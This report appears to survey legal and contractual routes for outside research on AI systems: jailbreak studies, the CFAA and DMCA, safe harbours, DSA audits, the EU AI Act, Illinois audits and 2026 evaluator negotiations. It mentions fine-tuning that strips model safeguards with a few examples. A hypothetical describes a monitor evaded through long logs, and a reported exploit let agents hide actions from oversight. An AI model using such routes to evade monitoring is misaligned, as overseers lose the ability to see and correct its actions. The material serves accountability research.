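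Suspensions and rate limits can also determine which systems a study covers. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreak prompts, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments because Ernie was optimised for Chinese and because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspensions, which limited the researchers to a small experiment on it.

Both the filters discussed earlier and hidden instructions in the system prompt can cause a refusal. Filters can also miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. In a 200-request test of Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails that the office cites, the filters blocked 97% to 99% of harmful requests and 2% to 5% of harmless ones. A researcher can narrow down the cause of a refusal by sending the same prompt through the chat website and the API, since the website may have filters that the API lacks. If the model refuses on the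 website but answers through the API, the website's filters or hidden instructions are a likely cause. If it refuses in both places, the cause remains unknown.

Independent researchers can test a commercial product only after its release, when the public is already using it, and they cannot test models that a company keeps for internal use.

### US law on computer access and copy protection

Besides breach of contract, researchers in the United States have to consider two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. Many violations are also crimes.

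In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people who are entitled to obtain information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. The decision probably helps someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through a valid account. It is less helpful to someone who opens a new account after a ban, because the company has withdrawn its permission.

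Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. The policy does not prevent a company from suing, and it defines such research as work on security flaws, so a study of racial bias in a chatbot might not count.

Companies have already described unwelcome testing as hacking. Longpre and colleagues note that OpenAI accused the *New York Times* of hacking when it tried to have the newspaper's copyright lawsuit dismissed. As a litigant, the newspaper was not an independent researcher in the usual sense, but a company could describe a researcher's jailbreak in the same way.

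The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions. In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss requested one to cover research on bias in generative AI. Supporters, including academic researchers and the Hacking Policy Council, an advocacy group, wanted to extend it to research on other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency that the office must consult, also supported enabling the research.

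Groups representing app makers and copyright owners opposed the exemption. They argued that it was too broad and could cover DVD players and televisions that contain AI. They also argued that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of service, which the office has no power to set aside.

The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, largely agreed with the second argument and recommended refusing the exemption. The Librarian of Congress adopted all her recommendations that October, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the decision was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

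The U.S. Copyright Office refused the exemption mainly because it thought that researchers' usual methods did not violate section 1201 in the first place. Its reasoning on each method was as follows:

- **New accounts.** A password system is a technical measure of the kind the law protects. But most district courts that have considered the question have held that someone who logs in with valid credentials does not circumvent it, even if they had no permission to use those credentials. Hacking the login system would be a different matter.
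- **Rate limits.** A rate limit requires users to wait, whereas the law covers measures that require some information or process to gain access. A program that slows its queries after an error message is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to write one. On thin evidence, the office took the same view of switching between internet addresses.
- **Jailbreak prompts.** An almost infinite variety of prompts gets past a model's safeguards, so the safeguards do not effectively control access. The system also processes a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt.
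- **Fine-tuning.** Training a model further can weaken its safeguards even when nobody intends it, so a claim under section 1201 would face several difficulties.

The office added that it was not approving any of this conduct. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, whose co-author Harley Geiger had represented the Hacking Policy Council at the hearing, welcomed the reasoning. The reasoning gives researchers an argument if a company threatens them under section 1201, but they still have no exemption, and breaking encryption for research on non-security flaws probably remains illegal. It also doesn't cover the CFAA or contract law, so a researcher who opens a new account after a ban may be safe under section 1201 but still exposed under those laws.

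The 2024 decision created no exemption for AI research, so supporters have none to renew and must request a new one in the round now under way. Petitions were due by 24 August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On 28 October, the office published its proposed rule, which groups the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so researchers are unlikely to get a new one before October 2027.

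### The safe harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. Both would cover research into anything the system does, including behaviour that the usage policy forbids people to elicit.

The first was a *legal safe harbour*. The company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued, it would say publicly that the researcher had acted in good faith. Most importantly, the company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that judgement for themselves at the time, so researchers depended on the goodwill of a company their findings might embarrass.

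A company can waive only its own claims, so it cannot protect anyone from prosecution. In some places it is a crime to knowingly make a model produce certain images, even for a test. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to deal with that risk through legislation or prosecution policies.

The second commitment was a *technical safe harbour* against account suspension. Even without being sued, a researcher can lose their account and be unable to finish the study. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict a study because its results might harm the company's interests. It would also offer an appeal and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

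In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the rules, avoid harming users, and not deliberately access other people's data. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. This would delay publication, but the company would have no right to block it.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress had encouraged such protections for security research but not yet for AI safety.

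### Would a safe harbour protect criminals?

The main objection is that people with bad intentions would claim the same protection. Someone caught extracting instructions for malware could say they were testing the safeguards.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards. Someone who found a flaw, told nobody and used it would have broken the rules and could still be sued or prosecuted. The bug bounty company HackerOne takes a similar approach to security research. The standard terms in its *Safe Harbor* exclude research conducted for extortion.

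This is a good reply for the legal safe harbour. A promise not to sue is of little use to criminals, because they cannot rely on it without showing that they followed the rules.

The technical safe harbour is harder to defend by pointing to later review, because a review cannot take back instructions that a model has already given. If a developer had to leave a suspicious account open while it investigated, a malicious user would gain time. Longpre and colleagues accept that distinguishing researchers from attackers is the difficult part, and offer two solutions.

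One solution is to have universities, public bodies or nonprofits vet applicants in advance. Each organisation would use its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse traced to them. The University of Michigan had already acted as a trusted intermediary for outside research on Meta's social media data. The other solution is to allow appeals against suspensions. The company would have to answer within a set time and give reasons, ideally with an independent reviewer.

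An appeals process does little to help criminals, since the company can still suspend an account the moment it suspects misuse. Staff would need time to handle appeals, and the researcher might lose a few weeks. Vetting in advance is better suited to dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, where even one answer could do harm. However, it favours people with institutional backing, which an artist like Southen might not have. The authors acknowledge that a company could also accept only a few partners or leave out its critics.

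### What developers have promised

Developers' promises to researchers mostly cover security. The table draws on Longpre and colleagues' comparison from March 2024 and IBM's policy of February 2025. Companies revise these policies, so a researcher should read the current version before starting and save a dated copy.

| Developer | Date | What it offered | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2024 | A researcher programme, a bug bounty, a safe harbour that included academic research on model safety, and appeals against enforcement | It was unclear exactly which research the safe harbour covered |
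| Anthropic | March 2024 | A researcher programme and a safe harbour for security research | Anthropic alone decided what counted as good faith |
| Google | March 2024 | A bug bounty and some explanation of enforcement decisions | No sign of an appeals process |
| Meta | March 2024 | A researcher programme, a bug bounty, a safe harbour for security research, and downloadable weights | Meta alone decided what counted as good faith, and could revoke access even to Llama 2 |
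| Midjourney | March 2024 | Appeals against enforcement | No safe harbour; its terms threatened to recover money from users who knowingly infringed intellectual property |
| IBM | February 2025 | A safe harbour for good-faith security research | It covered security flaws and vulnerabilities |

OpenAI added research on model safety to its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, so public pressure can change these policies. On its security page, OpenAI invites outsiders to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" through its bug bounty. This wording covers security problems, such as a stolen password, more clearly than discriminatory outputs, such as a chatbot giving women worse career advice than men.

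IBM (2025) defines protected research as testing or investigating "a security flaw or vulnerability", so someone who found that a model discriminated against loan applicants would have to argue that discrimination is a vulnerability to be protected.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can use to authorise testing of their AI systems and protect the testers. It covers AI safety and other unintended behaviour, according to CyberScoop, and builds on the Justice Department's policy and HackerOne's earlier terms for security research. The safe harbor addresses the gap in IBM's definition, but only for companies that adopt it. HackerOne sells bug bounty services to such companies and has a commercial interest in the framework.

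### Reporting a flaw and publishing the study

Researchers who find a flaw have to decide whom to tell and how much to publish. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found no settled practice. Some researchers shared their findings only with close contacts, which delayed public warnings and made the work harder to reproduce. Companies varied widely in how they handled reports, and even in whether they answered them.

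To address this problem, Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for AI flaw reports and rules of engagement for researchers in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They also wanted developers to run disclosure programmes that covered much more than security and gave researchers a legal safe harbour. Their third proposal was a shared system for sending reports to everyone a flaw might affect. Without such a system, a researcher who reported Zou's strings of random text to one developer would have left the others exposed.

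A good log already contains most of what a flaw report needs: the version, the time, the settings, the exact prompt and the share of attempts that succeeded. The share matters because models do not give the same answer every time, so a developer who tries a prompt once and sees nothing wrong may dismiss a flaw that appears in one attempt out of five.

The published study should include the same information. If a working attack would help criminals, the researcher can withhold the prompts and give them to other researchers who agree to check the result. Readers then have to trust those researchers, much as METR's readers have to trust METR on redacted evidence. But here the researcher decides what to withhold and can release it later.

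### A flaw that several groups found

Research on fine-tuning shows how much outsiders can establish without a contract. Some developers let customers fine-tune a commercial model through an API. The customer uploads examples of the desired behaviour, and the developer trains a private version of the model on its own servers.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of harmful behaviour. This cost less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the model's safeguards, though less severely, so a business could damage them without intending to.

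In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), Zhan and colleagues found the same weakness in a stronger model. They removed GPT-4's protections with as few as 340 examples and reported a 95% success rate. Longpre and colleagues cite both papers, and a third by Yang and colleagues, as examples of independent research that exposed flaws.

The groups used different models and training examples, so these were not exact replications. An exact repeat would have confirmed the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the second study gave better support for the general claim by making it unlikely that the weakness was peculiar to one model or one set of examples. Qi and colleagues also tested Llama 2, which anyone with a copy of the weights can test again, even if OpenAI changes or withdraws its own models.

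The researchers could not find out whether OpenAI had known about the weakness when it launched the service, how many customers had unknowingly weakened their models' safeguards, or whether criminals had already used the method. Any answers would be in the company's internal test reports, customer records and monitoring logs, which people with ordinary accounts cannot see.

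## Access through laws and public institutes

A few legislatures have required companies to submit to outside scrutiny, though these laws mostly cover online platforms and employers. Whether such a law helps depends on who gets access, what they may see, what they must keep confidential, and what they or the company must publish.

### Auditors under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must open their records to auditors under Article 37 and to vetted researchers under Article 40. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the text of the Act.

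| | Audit (Article 37) | Vetted research (Article 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | A firm that the platform hires and pays, at least once a year | Researchers at a research organisation, independent of commercial interests, whom a national regulator approves |
| To what | All relevant data and premises, and answers to oral or written questions | The data that the regulator tells the platform to provide, for a study of systemic risks in the EU |
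| Confidentiality | Professional secrecy, which continues after the audit but must not impair it | Conditions set by the regulator, which can include an NDA |
| Publication | The platform publishes the report and may remove confidential information | The researchers make their results available free of charge |

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections or children. If a platform removes passages from its public audit report, Article 42 requires it to send regulators the full report and explain the removals.

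The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors very deep access, but Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that they had made little use of it. Holznagel read most of the first audit reports, which nineteen companies published at the end of 2024.

The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) reported that Facebook cooperated fully with its audit. But EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, including the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, because the European Commission was investigating Facebook and might have contrary evidence. KPMG left similar gaps in its audit of TikTok. Both firms also skipped the duty to give researchers access to public data, so researchers could not learn from these audits whether the two platforms were meeting it.

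The Act allows for gaps in an audit, but an auditor who was "unable" to audit something must explain why. The dispute is over whether an official investigation makes an auditor unable to do the work. Holznagel thinks it does not, and the audit of X supports him. The Commission was also investigating X's risk assessments, but FTI Consulting still audited them and reported that it had seen no evidence of a "robust and effective" process.

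FTI also found many more problems than the other auditors. This is weak evidence that FTI was the better auditor, because X may comply less than other platforms, as Holznagel acknowledges.

EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. The firm therefore copied out the legal text and used Meta's definitions of vague terms where Meta had provided them. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook had defined as 72 hours. Holznagel objects that such an audit measures compliance with the platform's reading of the law. Still, the reports made these definitions public, so outsiders can now dispute them.

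The auditors were even more cautious about algorithms. EY inspected the documentation and code of YouTube's recommender systems, which choose the videos users see. It confirmed that their main parameters matched YouTube's public description, but declined to give any assurance on the algorithms' design, operation or monitoring. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. Although EY had access to the code, readers cannot learn from its report whether the recommender systems are safe.

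### A vetted researcher's application

Suppose a sociologist at a Dutch university wants to know whether a video platform recommends videos about self-harm to teenagers. Public posts will not tell her what the platform showed to whom. She could ask for records of what users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations and the results of tests on new features, all of which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists as examples of data that researchers can request. The regulation sets out most of the procedure:

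1. She looks through the platform's data catalogue, which describes the data it holds and suggests ways to provide access. The catalogue need not be complete, and she may ask for data it leaves out.
2. She applies through an EU portal. The application must document her affiliation, her independence from commercial interests and her funding. She has to explain which data she needs, why she needs them, what could go wrong and how she would protect them. If the data are available elsewhere, she must justify asking the platform for them. She also commits to making her results available free of charge.
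3. She sends the application either to the Dutch regulator, for a first assessment, or directly to the regulator in the country where the platform is established. For many platforms this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to start with their own regulator because it expects so many applications.
4. The regulator where the platform is established has 80 working days to decide. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" with the dates and conditions of access, and publishes an overview.
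5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only because it does not have the data, or because access would seriously endanger its service's security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator's decision stands if mediation fails, although either side can go to court.
6. The platform provides the data, along with whatever the researcher needs to understand them, such as codebooks and records of changes.

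Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver* calculates that the time limits add up to a maximum of 175 working days, or almost nine months: 80 days for the decision, 30 for requested changes and 65 for mediation. The process could take longer, because the regulator may extend the first deadline if it gives reasons, and a court case would have its own timetable.

Unlike in a private contract, the regulator sets the confidentiality terms, although the platform can suggest conditions. The regulator may require an NDA or a secure computing environment, where the researcher can analyse data without taking a copy away. But the conditions must allow her to achieve her research aims, and the operator of a secure environment must provide enough computing power. The platform may not add its own rules on deleting data or limit the use of standard analytical tools.

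Under the regulation, a platform's commercial interests can be a reason to change how a researcher gets the data, but they are not grounds for automatic refusal. The platform also has no right under the regulation to approve her paper. However, the Irish regulator can end her access if she no longer meets the conditions, according to Mondaq.

Vetting requires a link to a research organisation, so a researcher at a nonprofit may not qualify. *Researchers' access to data*, from the Romanian regulator ANCOM, describes a second route, under Article 40(12), that is open to researchers at nonprofits. This route covers only publicly available data, so it could help a researcher count public posts about self-harm but would not show which teenagers saw them.

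### The first applications

The data-access rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that most concerned social media and that the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features.

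No researcher had obtained any data by the next day, a Commission official told Brandstätter for *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). The rules had been in force for about 29 weeks, or 145 weekdays, so even an application from the first day could still have been within the 175-day maximum. The delay alone does not prove that regulators or platforms broke the rules, but it does mean that the vetted route had produced no findings in its first half-year, and that nobody could yet judge whether platforms would provide usable data.

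Enforcement so far has concerned the older duty to give researchers access to public data. The Commission has opened several proceedings, accepted commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress, and fined X. The Commission therefore seems willing to act on researchers' access, but these cases do not show how it would handle a platform that claimed its recommendation data were a trade secret.

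The Act's scope is the main limit for research on AI. European Commission (2025) guidance confirms that researchers can request data only from designated platforms and search engines. They could study an AI feature on a designated social network, but not a model that a developer uses only internally.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks. The office may do so if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

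The office can demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since August 2026.

Article 92 gives outsiders no right to apply, so the sociologist could take part only if the Commission appointed her. Everyone involved must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the article does not require the Commission to publish what it finds. The Commission can force a developer to fix a problem, so the public may benefit from an evaluation even if it never sees the evidence.

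The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further in opening models to outsiders. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, calls for signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches early and finds no qualified evaluator.

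Charnock and colleagues say the "appropriate" access that the Code asks for can mean best practice, the state of the art or "more innovative" processes. Their access levels interpret these phrases but do not bind developers, so an evaluator who wants log-probabilities or fine-tuning still has to negotiate for them.

The Code is more specific about the period after release. Signatories should give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its reasoning text, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer publishes the criteria for selecting these evaluators. Unlike most of the developers' promises described earlier, this commitment is not limited to research on security flaws.

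Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, access users' confidential data without permission, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

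The Code's protection for evaluators is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but its usual delay is shorter than their 90 days. Its main weakness is that the developer still selects the evaluators, so someone who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account without applying cannot count on the same protection. The Code also binds only those who sign it, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

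### Illinois and the first state audit requirement

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. From 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to commission an audit every year if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year.

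Illinois's AI safety law adds an auditor to verify that large developers follow their plans for managing catastrophic risks. California and New York require large developers to publish such plans, but the law firm Akerman points out that neither state had a clear way to verify that developers followed them. Another law firm, Skadden, notes in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois otherwise broadly follows those two states.

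The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. These materials should include decision records and internal test reports. The Act does not mention staff interviews or model tests, so an auditor who needs either would have to argue that the wording covers it or that normal auditing standards require it.

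The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main duties, which include writing a safety framework, following it and publishing summaries of risk assessments. The developer decides most of what goes into the framework. An auditor could therefore find that a company had faithfully followed a weak framework, which would not be evidence that its models are safe.

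For security, a developer can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. A ban on notes could seriously hamper an auditor who needs to compare hundreds of pages or return to the evidence when someone challenges the report.

The developer must publish the report, with a summary of the findings, within 30 days of receiving it. The developer cannot suppress an unfavourable report, but may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit.

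The state gets the same redacted report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version, although the developer must keep one for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. But the Act exempts unredacted reports the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials might obtain some.

The Act lets a company redact the audit report before the attorney general sees it, which is a serious weakness. If an auditor wrote that a developer released a model before completing its own tests, the company could redact the passage as a trade secret, and the attorney general would see only a blank space and the company's explanation. The auditor would know what the passage said but might be bound by confidentiality, and the Act gives auditors no say over redactions. Under the DSA, by contrast,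 regulators receive the complete report and can check what was redacted.

### Proposals and pledges elsewhere in the United States

Two California bills introduced in 2025 focused on those who assess AI. In its original form, SB 813 would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped developers defend themselves against lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. A register can help developers and the public avoid bad auditors, but it does not give auditors any right of access.

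Existing incident-reporting duties do little to fill the gap. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger California's reporting law, SB 53, because the law defines critical incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Illinois defines them similarly, so a company might not have to report a comparable break-in there either. The three outside investigators worked on OpenAI's terms, which let the company redact any non-public information from their report.

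DLA Piper says independent audits are under consideration at the federal level, citing a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Auditors gain no access from a draft, or from a pending bill such as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House of Representatives, unless Congress passes it. If Congress did require audits, the Illinois law would let developers comply with the federal rules instead, but only if Illinois had designated those rules as at least substantially equivalent to its own.

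President Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026. It is a voluntary pledge that does not define what access auditors get. An auditor could not use it to demand a particular document, and a company that showed its auditor very little could still claim to have complied.

### New York City's hiring law

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent audits of hiring software that scores or sorts job applicants, although DLA Piper calls the Illinois Act the only AI law in the United States that requires third-party audits. The New York law is an example of how an audit mandate can fail.

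Employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most frequently selected group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio. It also gives the auditor no general right to inspect the tool, so the audit can be little more than calculations on data that the employer or vendor supplies.

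For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit on a website cannot tell whether the employer is exempt, mistaken or ignoring the law, an uncertainty that the paper's title calls "null compliance".

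In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, but the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department also relied largely on complaints, which are a poor way to find violations because applicants often do not know that software has rejected them.

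Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Its thresholds are figures for revenue and computing power, which leave less room for interpretation than "substantially". From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state to operate there, so officials should have a list of the companies that owe an audit. They will easily notice a missing report, but a superficial one will be much harder to detect, especially when they see only the redacted copy.

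### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for their governments. CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Neither institute can compel a developer to provide a model, so both depend on agreements.

The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in 2024 provide for access to major new models before and after release. One reason for developers to agree is that government testers can bring expertise on subjects such as nuclear weapons that private evaluators rarely have, and may be able to use classified information. A developer may also be more willing to show an unreleased model to a government body than to a small nonprofit.

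Being part of a government does not guarantee an institute good terms of access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the British institute was one of the evaluators that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It can ask for more time, but it cannot order a developer to delay a release.

In a February 2024 statement of its approach, the British institute said it would publish only some of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related information. It also planned to keep details of its methods confidential so that developers could not tailor their models to the tests. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the published results harder for other researchers to reproduce. When there is no report on a model, readers cannot tell whether the institute tested it and kept the results private or never had access.

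The institutes have more freedom with open-weight models, which they can download and run without the developer's permission. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance and security. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, so the comparison is worth checking, and other researchers can do that with the same weights.

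## What a confidentiality agreement with an auditor should settle

Outsiders with no legal right of access have to negotiate for it. The contract normally includes confidentiality clauses, which determine how much of what an evaluator learns can be made public.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring system catches nearly all unauthorised actions by the AI agents it runs internally. An evaluator stages 200 such actions, and the monitor misses 60 of them because it reads only the beginning of long activity logs. The public most needs to know that the monitor missed 30% of the actions. The cause would help other researchers judge the finding, but it is also a trade secret, and publishing it before the developer fixes the monitor would show others how to evade it. The evaluator's report could differ greatly depending on the contract.

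### The negotiations of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But in mid-October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The two people said the companies wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

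Reuters had also seen a contract of the kind developers already use with some evaluators. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely ask this of the firms they work with. But an ordinary supplier has no duty to inform the public, so the public loses much more when the clause binds an evaluator.

Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, so it may have been accurate for some of them. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while those evaluators learned how its models operate.

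OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

At least one of OpenAI's agreements had been stricter than that. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Soni and Mehraj write in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They expected more transparency in future evaluations.

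### The case for control

According to Reuters, the companies mainly worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. This worry is reasonable because several developers want the same few evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI are also seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible stock market listings, and a leaked training method could be worth a great deal.

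Misuse is another reason to control what gets published. In tests, METR and Redwood found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Publishing the details before OpenAI had patched it would have been reckless. Even a Canadian government institute that favours maximum transparency makes exceptions for jailbreak methods and for test questions about weapons or hacking, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on the test because they have seen the answers.

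Anthropic's argument about new evaluators concerns their competence. Someone unfamiliar with a model could mistake a fault in the test for a fault in the model, and a false headline about it would be hard to correct.

Evaluators answer that a trade secret can also be evidence of risk, as in METR's study of Anthropic's research. In the monitoring example, the monitor's method of sampling its logs is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A contract that protects every trade secret would therefore prevent the auditor from explaining the 30% miss rate, and perhaps from disclosing it.

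An agreement can address the developers' concerns without letting them block a whole report. It can let them remove particular details to prevent leaks, delay publication until they have fixed a flaw that could be misused, and correct errors that result from inexperience before the report is published. A right to approve the report would cover all of these concerns, but it would also let a company suppress a finding because it is embarrassing, even if it is accurate and harmless to publish.

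### What the evaluators asked for

In September, evaluators set out their minimum conditions in an open letter, since signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. It also argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

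METR published its own conditions on 14 October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. These conditions address ways a company can weaken a report without vetoing it, such as keeping staff from speaking frankly or delaying the report until it is too late to matter.

An older standard, AEF-1, covers some of the same topics. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum published it, with contributions from METR's staff. OpenAI told NPR in November 2026 that there were no standards for embedded evaluations. AEF-1 was not written specifically for embedded evaluations, but it covers most of the same subjects, and one of OpenAI's own assessors is using it.

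### The terms on offer

Anthropic announced three tiers of access on 15 October, a day after METR published its conditions. According to Reuters, evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. The top tier adds access close to an employee's.

OpenAI's new contracts followed in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week study of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) does the same for Apollo's four-month study of covert subversion by models. The table compares these arrangements with the summer's monitoring exercise.

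| Arrangement | What the evaluator may examine | Who controls publication | What the evaluator may say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | A narrow subject | Anthropic, which must approve the report | Anthropic approves this along with the rest |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | The evaluator, subject to redaction | May challenge them publicly |
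| Anthropic, top tier (METR) | Most of what the company's own risk assessors see | The evaluator, subject to redaction in narrow categories | May challenge them publicly |
| OpenAI with METR and Redwood, July to August | Code, documentation and some technical staff | Summary only, which OpenAI could redact | Nothing independently |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Agreed claims about particular models and periods | Apollo Research, subject to redaction | May explain how they affect its conclusions |
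| OpenAI with Transluce | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Transluce, subject to redaction; no results on internal-only models | May say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

At Anthropic, the important change in publication rights comes between the lowest and middle tiers. An evaluator who cannot get employee-level access should still press for middle-tier publication rights, since Anthropic has accepted that evaluators can have these rights without that level of access.

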